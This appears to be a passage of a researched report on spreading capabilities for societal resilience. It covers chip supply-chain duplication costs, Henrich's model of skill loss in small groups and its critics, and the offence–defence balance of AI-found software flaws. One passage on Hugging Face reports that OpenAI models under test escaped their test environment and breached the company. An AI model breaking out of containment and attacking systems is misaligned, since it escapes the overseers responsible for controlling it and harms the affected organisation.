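As *n* grows, the variance falls towards ρσ² but never below it. If ρ is 0.2, even a thousand suppliers cannot steady a country's income as well as five independent ones. If ρ fell to 0.1, the limit would be equivalent to ten independent suppliers. A society that already has many groups would therefore gain more from making them less alike than from adding more. These limits hold only for ordinary years, though, because a disaster can raise ρ.

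To make groups differ, someone has to know what they have in common, and often nobody does. Li and Anupindi cite a 2015 survey of 537 firms in which 29% of supply disruptions began with a supplier's supplier or further back, and 31% of organisations did not know where a disruption had started. Each firm can list its direct suppliers, but someone has to combine the lists to find the overlaps. Competitors have reasons to keep those lists secret, so a government or another trusted body may have to collect them. For each shared supplier, program or site, that body could then ask which groups would still be working a month after it stopped.

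## What is lost when a capability is split among smaller groups?

A society that knows which suppliers and programs its groups share can start to give each group its own. This costs money, and groups that end up too small may also lose skill. Computer chips illustrate the expense well because companies and governments have spent years working out what it would take to make them in more places.

### The price of making chips everywhere

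In 2021 factories in Taiwan and South Korea made all the world's most advanced chips, and at more than 50 points in the wider supply chain a single region held over 65% of the market. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, a report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimates the cost of ending this dependence completely by giving every region its own full supply chain. This would take at least $1 trillion of extra investment up front, and chips would cost 35–65% more than under the existing system.

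Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024) restate the figures slightly differently in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a later report from the same two organisations. They write that chips are 35–65% cheaper than they would be with local supply chains. This is a stronger claim, because if self-sufficiency would raise prices by 35–65%, today's prices are only 26–39% lower than they would otherwise be (1 − 1/1.35 and 1 − 1/1.65).

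The industry also has an interest in the estimate. SIA represents 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, and in the 2021 document it asks for $50 billion in federal incentives for new plants, which looks modest next to $1 trillion. The large figure is also an argument against full self-sufficiency, which could cut SIA's members off from foreign customers. This doesn't make the estimate wrong, but it is an estimate for the most expensive kind of spreading, in which every region duplicates everything. The $50 billion was meant to secure a minimum capacity for critical American needs, such as defence and infrastructure. The two sums are not directly comparable, since the $50 billion covers a single country and would have attracted private money on top.

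The cost of splitting depends mostly on fixed costs, which are the same for a small plant as for a large one. If fixed costs make up a share *φ* of the cost of running one plant, and *n* smaller plants replace it without changing total output, then

increase in total cost = (*n* − 1)*φ*

With *φ* at 10%, four plants cost 30% more than one. With *φ* at 60%, they cost 180% more.

A society avoids this penalty if demand is big enough to fill several full-sized plants. The chip industry expects to invest about $1 trillion through 2030 anyway, so governments can influence where the next plants go and pay only the extra cost of a more expensive location.

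The McKinsey Global Institute has modelled that extra cost by comparing plants in different countries that each process 400,000 silicon wafers a year into 28-nanometre chips, a type common in cars and industrial equipment. Without subsidies, a wafer cost about $4,000 in Germany, very roughly a third more than in Taiwan. A subsidy like the one Germany gave a recent project, worth roughly half the investment, would bring the cost down to about $3,000, close to the Taiwanese level.

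A plant costs at least twice as much to build in Europe or the United States as in Taiwan, excluding equipment. Most of the cost gap comes from labour and construction, because machines and materials, which account for about 60% of the cost in Taiwan, have similar prices everywhere. Starting production also usually takes at least 24 months in Europe or the United States, compared with 12 to 16 in Taiwan.

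A customer's experience suggests a smaller gap. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from the Arizona plant of TSMC, Taiwan's largest chip maker, would cost between 5% and 20% more than chips from Taiwan. But that was the price for one buyer, and the plant received American subsidies.

Spreading out chip-making is slow even with a lot of public money. Varadarajan and colleagues predicted that the American share of world chip-making capacity would rise from 10% to 14% by 2032, and that it would have fallen to 8% without government action. The McKinsey Global Institute expects the Americas to become the largest destination for chip investment in 2029. New plants also buy their specialised machines from the same few suppliers as the old ones, so they spread out the final stage of production but not the supply of shared inputs.

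Some of Taiwan's advantage comes from its workers, who produce about 30% more per hour than workers in mainland China. In a large cluster, staff move between chip makers and their suppliers and take their know-how with them. Staff at a small, isolated plant have fewer people to learn from.

### How a group becomes too small to keep a skill

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich turned this idea into mathematics. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagines *N* people with different levels of skill at something like making fishing nets. In each generation:

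1. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person.
2. The typical copy is worse than the original by an amount *α*.
3. The copies vary by an amount that depends on *β*, so a few learners surpass the person they copied, through luck or experiment.

Henrich assumes that the copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. On this curve the best of *N* people is, on average, *β* ln *N* better than the group's mean. The long tail also makes the average copy better than the typical one, by *βε*, where *ε* is a constant of about 0.577. Average skill therefore gains *β* ln *N* because everyone copies the best person, loses *α* because copying is hard, and gains *βε* from the lucky few:

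change in average skill = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

The skill survives only if this is not negative. Setting it to zero gives the minimum number of learners:

*N*\* = e^(*α*/*β* − *ε*)

The ratio *α*/*β* measures how hard the skill is to pass on, and each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the minimum by about 2.7. The table compares one population of 4,000 learners with the same people split into eight isolated groups.

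| Difficulty (*α*/*β*) | Minimum number of learners | 4,000 together | Eight groups of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 83 | Keep the skill | Keep the skill |
| 7 | About 616 | Keep the skill | Lose the skill |
| 9 | About 4,550 | Lose the skill | Lose the skill |

At a difficulty of 7, the united population gains about 1.9*β* of skill per generation, while each group of 500 loses about 0.2*β*. Such a slow decline could go unnoticed for a lifetime. The groups also can't rely on one another to preserve the skill, because all eight are losing it for the same reason.

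*N* is the number of people who learn a particular skill, which can be far smaller than the population. In a self-reliant community of 10,000, a trade that employs one person in a hundred has 100 learners. By this formula, that number is enough for a skill with a difficulty of 5 but much too small for one with a difficulty of 7.

### Tasmania, and the doubts about it

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years or so. Fish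 bones also disappeared from the Tasmanian archaeological record.

About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich excludes children and older people, then halves the remainder because men and women did different work. This leaves about 800 learners for any one skill. The model can also explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly over the same period, since easier skills need fewer learners.

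A harsh climate is a poor alternative explanation, because the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the colder southern tip of South America, had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

The archaeological evidence is much weaker than the story suggests. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) points out that bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. People could easily make these by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. The fish bones are also disputed, because they may have come from the stomachs of seals.

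Vaesen and colleagues also reject the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In small societies, most children learn largely from their parents, and in simulations where they learn only from parents, population size has no consistent effect on skill. Henrich had anticipated part of this objection. If learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, his formula is multiplied by *p*, so skill changes more slowly but the minimum number stays the same. This result depends on the formula's assumption that learning from parents causes no loss on average, which is optimistic for a skill that is supposed to be hard to copy.

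The result also depends on how complexity is defined. Henrich calls a skill complex if it is hard to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) defined complexity by how much a thing's parts depend on one another, and found that population size matters much less under that definition.

Tests on real societies have mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had more varied and more complex tools. But Vaesen, Collard and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, and only two found the predicted link. Even those two may have detected the effect of specialisation, because larger societies have more specialists, who can master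 harder skills by practising them all day.

An experiment with paper planes suggests the opposite. Fay, de Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, showed people the planes of one, two or four earlier participants before they made their own. Of these three groups, only those who saw a single plane improved over successive generations, perhaps because several designs were too much to remember. However, people working alone improved about as much as those who saw one plane, so the task may be too simple to show the benefits of having many people to learn from.

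A figure like 616 is therefore not a sound basis for planning a reserve. Even allowing for the criticism, hard skills need enough people who practise them and pass them on, and training can partly make up for small numbers. In the model, good teaching and manuals reduce the skill's difficulty, *α*. If they lowered it from 7 to 6, the minimum would fall from 616 learners to about 227, and the groups of 500 would keep the skill.

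### What partial separation adds

Splitting people up can also make them more inventive, because it stops everyone from settling on the same idea too early. Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this with a computer game in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students played in groups of six.

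Each student tried to stop a virus by mixing three ingredients into a remedy. Two of the 56 possible mixtures each unlocked a new ingredient, which opened one of two separate paths, A or B, to further discoveries. A student could make a lot of progress on one path, but the best remedies needed the third discovery from both.

In some groups, each member saw all the others' remedies after each of the 72 trials. The other groups were split into three pairs. Partners saw each other's remedies, and in the second half of the game a member of one pair occasionally visited another pair.

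| | Fully connected groups | Partially connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third discovery on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Reached the third discovery on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Reached both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups did better at first. Students quickly copied whatever worked, so a whole group ended up on one path, and switching to the other would have meant accepting worse remedies for a while. These groups stopped improving after 35 trials on average. Separation did not guarantee variety, though. In three of the five partially connected groups that failed to reach both discoveries, all three pairs had happened to choose the same path.

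Derex and Boyd designed the game so that students could win only by combining the two paths, and a student who saw a new ingredient could use it at once. A pair therefore gained from isolation without the risk, present in Henrich's model, of forgetting what it knew.

Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021), in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, simulated similar discoveries in networks of 64 to 324 people. When each discovery went immediately to all of the inventor's contacts, fully connected populations took longer than partially connected ones to combine the two lines of invention. The logarithm of their time was on average 65% higher, so if a partially connected network needed 10 rounds, a fully connected one would need about 45.

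When discoveries passed to one person at a time, the figure was only 3%, or about 11 rounds instead of 10. Full connection therefore does harm mainly when discoveries reach everyone at once. Larger populations were faster under both rules, and the pattern of connections mattered less than chance. In large populations, the clustered networks that combined discoveries fastest were the slowest to spread the result to most people.

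The gains from combining ideas can be large. Ten inventions make 45 possible pairs, but two isolated groups with five inventions each can make only 10 pairs each, or 20 in total. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) simulated a population that had about 40,000 tools when undivided and about 8,000 when split into two isolated halves. The difference is so large partly because they assumed that every pair of major inventions makes a useful tool. Rare visits between the halves caused a burst of invention that then faded, while frequent visits permanently raised the number of tools.

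So groups with too little contact forget skills and cannot combine what they know, while groups with too much contact have little left to combine. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) models both effects together, assuming that more complex inventions are harder to copy accurately. In the model, very fragmented populations produced many ideas but could not keep the complex ones, while unified populations kept complex ideas but produced too few different ones. For a given population size, complexity grew fastest when the population was partly fragmented.

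The contact need not be very close, because *N* in Henrich's formula counts everyone a learner can learn from, including people in other groups. If the eight groups of 500 link up in pairs, each learner has 1,000 possible teachers, above the minimum of 616. The society keeps the skill and still has four separate traditions. In the simulations in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, sparse populations kept useful practices through hard times as long as they adopted practices from distant groups at least as fast as they lost them.

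A society may also have to choose between knowing many things and doing a few of them very well. In one model (Smolla and Akçay, 2019, *Cultural selection shapes network structure*), densely connected populations became expert in a few skills, while sparsely connected ones kept many skills at a lower standard. When conditions changed to favour breadth, some dense populations stayed dense. Variety may therefore be easier to preserve than to recreate after a shock.

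This favours exchanging apprentices and engineers between groups over sending every group the same instructions at once. Visitors keep a skill from being lost, and their hosts can decide what to adopt. But some groups will use worse methods for years, which is hard to defend if the method is a treatment for a disease.

### Hanson's worry about a single world culture

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed populating a refuge with hunter-gatherers, has applied similar reasoning to whole cultures in essays since 2024. A firm can try a new production method on its own, and may go bankrupt if the method is bad. But people share their norms about family, work and authority with the society around them, so nobody can easily test a different set. Hanson thinks these norms improved in the past mainly because societies with better-adapted norms grew or other societies copied those norms.

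That process needs many different cultures, strong pressure on each, and norms that change slowly enough for bad ones to disappear. Hanson argues that all three conditions have weakened. A few centuries ago the world had a huge number of peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war constantly threatened them. These have merged into national cultures and increasingly into a single world culture. Wealth and peace protect this culture from its mistakes, and its norms change quickly, so it can drift in a harmful direction with little to correct it. His main example is the fall in birth rates, which he expects to shrink the population and slow innovation. He thinks insular, fast-growing groups such as the Amish may eventually replace the dominant culture.

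"Adapted" only means good at spreading. The old process worked through hunger and conquest, and it often favoured societies that were cruel to their own members and neighbours. People can also change a norm because of evidence or argument, without waiting for a society to collapse.

The evidence from birth rates is ambiguous too. Birth rates have fallen in countries as different as South Korea, Italy and Iran. Hanson can take that as a sign of a shared world culture, but cities, schooling and contraception could lower birth rates even in cultures that remain distinct. Nobody has measured how much variety cultural selection needs, or how much remains.

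The argument is more convincing as a warning about correlated failure than as a forecast of decline, because groups that share a culture may all take the same bad risk. Cultural variety is also difficult to create on purpose, unlike a second chip factory, which a government can pay for. Groups with very different values may also be less willing to help one another in an emergency.

### What can be split cheaply

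Little is lost by splitting a capability if its fixed costs are low and a small group can keep up the skill. Some capabilities meet only one condition, as these rough judgements show.

| Capability | Fixed costs | Skilled people needed | Smallest group that could sensibly hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing staple crops, disinfecting water | Low | Few, and others can learn quickly | A town |
| Maintaining an important program | Almost none for a copy | A team that knows the code well | A large firm or a small country |
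| Making common antibiotics | Moderate | Specialists in several fields | A medium-sized country |
| Making older types of chip | High | A large, experienced workforce | A large country or an alliance |
| Making the most advanced chips | Extremely high | Very many, and only three companies have them | A continent, at great expense |

It is especially easy to overestimate how widely a capability has spread when it depends on software. A thousand towns can each store a copy of a program for almost nothing, but the copies don't give them the capability if nobody there can repair the program.

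What is lost also depends on which skills the split separates. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers taught some sticklebacks to find their way to a feeder and others to get inside it. Shoals with both kinds of fish reached the food faster than shoals with only one. Similarly, a region with surgeons but no anaesthetists cannot perform major surgery.

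Groups that are too small for the best version of a capability can often keep a simpler one. The most advanced chips go into smartphones and AI data centres, but much older designs control household appliances and industrial motors, and more companies know how to make them. A region that wants its water pumps to keep working could make the older kind and leave the most advanced chips to others. Its factory would still struggle to compete with established Asian plants, which have already paid for much of their equipment by selling these chips at high prices when they were new. It would probably need subsidies or customers willing to pay more for a local supply.

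## Does a shared capability help defenders more than attackers?

An extra antibiotics factory may be expensive, but it threatens nobody. An extra laboratory that can alter viruses, or an extra team that can find flaws in other people's software, makes the capability harder to lose but easier to misuse. For such capabilities, a society has to weigh the two risks against each other.

### The safest number of holders

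Suppose a shock arrives this year. Each of *n* holders loses the capability with probability *q* and misuses it with probability *p*, all independently. Adding the chance of total loss to the earlier formula for misuse gives

combined risk = *q*ⁿ + 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table shows the result if *q* is 10% and *p* is 0.1%.

| Number of holders | Chance that all lose it | Chance that someone misuses it | Sum |
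|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.10% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.20% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.40% | 0.41% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Three holders are best, and four are almost as good. Another holder is worth adding as long as it reduces the chance of loss by more than it increases the chance of misuse, which is roughly when *q*ⁿ(1 − *q*) is greater than *p*. The next table gives the best number of holders for other values, with the combined risk in brackets.

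| | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 1% | 1 or 2 (2.0%) | 2 (0.21%) | 2 (0.03%) |
| *q* = 10% | 2 (3.0%) | 3 (0.40%) | 4 (0.05%) |
| *q* = 50% | 6 (7.4%) | 9 (1.1%) | 13 (0.14%) |

Nobody knows *p* to within a factor of ten for any real capability. But when *q* is 10%, a tenfold error in *p* changes the best number of holders by only one. The best number depends more on how easily holders lose the capability.

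The sum gives loss and misuse equal weight. If misuse would do ten times as much harm as loss, the best number of holders in the first table falls from three to two, and if it would do a hundred times as much, a single holder is best. The best number also falls to two if a shock arrives only one year in ten. A shared input that fails 1% of the time raises the lowest sum from 0.40% to about 1.4%, but three holders are still best.

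A more serious omission is that *p* never changes, so each new holder only adds danger. Real holders may also find and repair weaknesses, which makes misuse harder for everyone. Suppose each additional holder cuts everyone's chance of successful misuse by 10%. The yearly risk of misuse then rises from 0.1% with one holder to about 0.39% with ten, but falls to about 0.03% with fifty. If sharing improves defences this much, the risk is highest with an intermediate number of holders.

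### What gives one side the advantage

Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence–defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that a single measure of it is probably neither feasible nor desirable, because the term can refer to how often attacks happen, how much damage they do or what they cost. A new tool could make attacks both rarer and more destructive. It is more useful to ask what sharing a particular capability would change.

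Attackers can often adopt a new tool sooner than defenders. A criminal can use it the day it appears, while a hospital has to test it, train staff and find the money. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that exploiting one existing weakness usually takes less coordination than defending a whole system.

Defenders often benefit from better access to the systems they protect. A company can read its own source code, test changes and watch its network from the inside, whereas an outsider may have to guess how the system works.

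Copying also tends to help defenders, because one repair can protect millions of computers at almost no extra cost. But a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. A report from October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Repairs can also reach some people later than others. IBM and Red Hat fixed more than 400 flaws in widely used Java code through a programme for business customers. Everyone else has to wait for the public version, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026).

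Weak defenders may gain nothing from a tool they cannot use. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that predictions of a long-run defensive advantage assume that organisations will invest in defence. A large technology company may employ people to hunt for unknown flaws, but a small school probably doesn't.

### More resources can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied what happens when both sides gain resources. In their model of software security, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so

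expected number of usable flaws = *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*

With 100 flaws and equally capable sides, the results are:

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search for them independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. If each side finds 10, attackers are left with 9 usable flaws on average. A tool that lets each side find 50 raises that number to 25, but if the tool improves until each side finds 90, the number falls back to 9. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, but eventually defenders fix so many that few are left for attackers.

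A wall works in a similar way. Walling off a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as walling off half, because an army can go around a half-wall. In 1940, Germany invaded France by going around the end of the Maginot Line.

The pattern holds only if defenders can eventually cover every point of attack, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is possible for missile defence. Suppose each side launches the same number of missiles and each defensive missile hits its target 80% of the time. If both launch 10, an average of 2 attacking missiles get through, and if both launch 100, an average of 20 do. Defenders cannot keep adding interceptors to close the gap, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

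The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides search independently. If both sides use similar tools, defenders are more likely to find the same flaws as attackers, which helps the defenders. Similarity is dangerous, however, when a society needs backups that fail for different reasons.

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it. Suppose defenders find 90 of the 100 flaws and attackers find 50. Attackers can use about 5 flaws if the defenders fix everything they find, but about 45 if the defenders fix only 12%. The speed of repair can therefore matter more than the quality of the search, as Anthropic and its partners found in 2026.

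### Bug-finding tools that everyone could use

Software engineers have for years shared powerful bug-finding tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs until something breaks. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that such tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but they came to be used mainly for defence, because defenders had deeper access to their own systems and paid for much of the tools' development.

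When malicious programs first spread across the internet, attackers briefly had a large advantage, and teenagers could take down major shopping sites and search engines. But restrictions could also have done damage. The American government once limited exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, then gave up after losing in court. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

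The fuzzer is a good but imperfect precedent for wide access. It finds flaws, but an attacker still has to work out how to exploit them. Claude Mythos Preview could do both. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software used on billions of devices, and built an attack that would have let someone run a convincing fake bank website. Maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

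Project Glasswing tested whether giving defenders a head start would help. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 organisations would join the original 50 or so. Many of the first partners make or maintain software that others depend on, so their repairs could protect far more people than those with access to the model.

Within about six weeks, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before.

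Repairs were much slower in other open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's update and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the AI models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
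| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and judged 94% of them real. People had to check most findings, write reports and design repairs, and they could not keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

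Companies that scanned their own code fixed far more flaws. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security service used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed from Anthropic's reports by November. The companies' flaws may have been less serious or easier to fix, so this is not a fair comparison of the models. But the difference suggests that staff who know the code and can change it may matter more than access to the most powerful model.

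A more critical assessment, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's more detailed public ledger. It also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged 19 of 34 published reports not to be security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine. The low rate of repair therefore partly reflects poor reports, as well as overworked maintainers.

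VulnCheck, a security company, found evidence that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it traced to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number could also be low because some flaws were fixed in time. Neither the 217 nor Anthropic's 629 covers everything that partners found and fixed in their own products, so both are poor measures of the whole project.

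The security expert Bruce Schneier calls Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that the model was better at finding flaws than its rivals, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details. If he is right about the model, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with other tools. Mozilla's results and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the model was a real advance, though they don't show how many of the flaws it found would have been missed by other models.

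### How long a head start lasts

A head start ends when attackers can obtain a similar capability. For AI, one limit is how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

The AI Security Institute measured this lag on cybersecurity tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months in most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed by four months on a set of 70 separate tasks and by nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test is better evidence of the models' relative skill than of the danger they pose to a well-defended company.

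In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, based on a newer Z.ai model. A model announced in April would therefore give defenders a head start until about October or November. By then, maintainers had fixed only an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. But AISI warns that earlier lags may not predict how soon open models will match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

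Restrictions can also hurt defenders during the head start. In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with a leading American model, but the model's safeguards, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers, hindered the work. The team used GLM-5.2 instead. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) then revealed that the attack came from models OpenAI was testing, which had escaped from their test environment, and not from an outsider with an open model.

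Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, sees this as a case for openness, because the systems that stopped one attack can help stop millions of others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls that claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. They can both be right, since Hugging Face had experts who could put an open model to work within days and most hospitals don't have such experts.

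### When a repair causes the failure

Faster repair is also risky, because a security patch can break the system it is meant to protect. In November 2026, within days of the Microsoft outage, American air traffic stopped for more than four hours, a software fault delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and an internal network failed at the US National Security Agency (NSA).

The NSA failure has the clearest reported link to an AI-found flaw. *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the failure to patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* (Higgins) reports that OpenAI researchers had discovered the flaw in October. The Cyprus Mail article also cites a Washington Sun report, based on three sources, that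 the NSA and Wall Street executives had told members of Congress that AI had identified the flaws that needed fixing.

Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* reports that Clayton gave Congress a more general explanation, blaming "routine upgrades", and saw no indication that the recent failures were related. The two accounts are compatible, because a routine upgrade can include a security patch, but the evidence for a link to AI is his earlier remark and what those three sources said about private conversations. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own outage.

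In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the head of a technology company argues that so many failures in one week are unlikely to be a coincidence. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thinks a common cause is very unlikely but cannot rule it out. The cluster alone is weak evidence of a common cause without a count of how often large systems normally fail.

The pressure to patch quickly is real, even if it caused few of the failures. Suppose an attack and a breakdown would be equally harmful, and an untested patch has a 1% chance of breaking a system, which ten days of testing reduces to 0.1%. If attackers have a 0.05% chance of exploiting the flaw each day, waiting adds about 0.5 percentage points of attack risk but removes 0.9 points of breakdown risk, so testing is worthwhile. If AI raises the daily chance of attack to 0.2%, waiting adds about 2 points of attack risk, and the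 organisation should install the patch at once.

Each organisation may be right to install updates quickly, but if they all do, they may install the same faulty update on the same day, as CrowdStrike's customers did. Chris Krebs, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency, expects the backlog of flaws to take a couple of years to clear, according to Townhall's *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages* (2026).

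### Why biology is harder to defend

The half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern that favours defenders fits biology poorly. Software has a finite set of flaws that its owner can repair, but nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses with an update.

| What affects the balance | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Vendors can send out a repair within days | A disease can spread while researchers are still testing a vaccine |
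| Access | Owners can inspect and change their code | Doctors can study the body but cannot redesign it |
| Copying | Another copy of a repair costs almost nothing | Every dose needs materials, a factory and delivery |
| Weak defenders | Automatic updates can protect them | They may depend on other countries for vaccines and tests |

Better technology may not close this gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable AI model might not find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but treatments spread slowly, which is a reason for caution.

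Defenders have some advantages before an attack begins. As Kapoor and Narayanan stress, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so screening DNA orders can help whether the information came from an AI model or a textbook.

Early detection helps if screening fails. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found twenty days earlier has a sixteenth as many cases. Health workers then have fewer people to treat and trace, and vaccine makers have more time. Detection tools and air filters are safe to share widely because they are of little use to an attacker. The case for restriction is strongest for knowledge that can be used to make a pathogen more dangerous but does little to improve treatment.

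### When to delay and then share

Permanent restriction is most reasonable when a capability is hard to reproduce, misuse could be catastrophic and no defence is foreseeable. Immediate release is better when most defenders can use a tool straight away and attackers could soon get something similar. Delay followed by wide release suits cases in between, where the capability will spread anyway but defenders can make lasting repairs first.

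The benefit of a delay depends on how quickly defenders make those repairs. If they fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, a six-month delay gives them time to fix about 47%. At 2% a month, they would fix only about 11% in that time, and reaching 47% would take more than two and a half years. Open models would probably have caught up long before then. When repair is this slow, hiring maintainers is likely to do more good than extending the restriction.

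A delay can also last too long. Once attackers have a similar tool, continuing to restrict the original mostly hurts defenders who were never given access. Judging by the measured lags, a restriction on an AI model for cybersecurity is useful for only months, so its supporters should say from the start when it will end or what would justify extending it.

Defenders with access need to be free to share what they learn. Quartz (2026) reported that Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, objected in May 2026 to any contract that would stop Glasswing's partners from warning others about urgent risks. A flaw that one bank finds may also exist at a thousand others, and finding it early helps those banks only if someone tells them about it.

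Developers can sometimes share the protection a capability provides without sharing the capability itself. In August 2026 Anthropic began letting businesses scan their code with Claude Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask the model to write an attack. In the combined-risk formula, this increases the number of organisations that benefit without adding as many that could misuse the model. Customers still depend on Anthropic, so the arrangement does little to prevent the capability from being lost.

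Sharing a capability also doesn't remove the shortage of people. Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, but credits pay for the use of AI models. A project with one unpaid maintainer still needs somebody to review the fixes.

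## Who pays for spare capability, and has it worked?

A volunteer who repairs a widely used program may protect millions of people, none of whom has to pay for the work. Economists call something a public good when people benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Manheim argues that the resilience of a whole system is a public good, so firms acting in their own interest will provide too little of it.

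### Why a sensible firm does without a backup

Suppose a company makes a chemical that towns need to treat their water, and its plant has a 1% chance of failing in any year. A failure would cost the company $100 million, everything it owns, and its customers $500 million. A backup that removed the risk would cost $3 million a year.

The backup would cost the company $3 million a year and save, on average, $1 million for the company and $5 million for its customers. The company declines it because it would be $2 million a year worse off, although society as a whole would gain $3 million (1 + 5 − 3).

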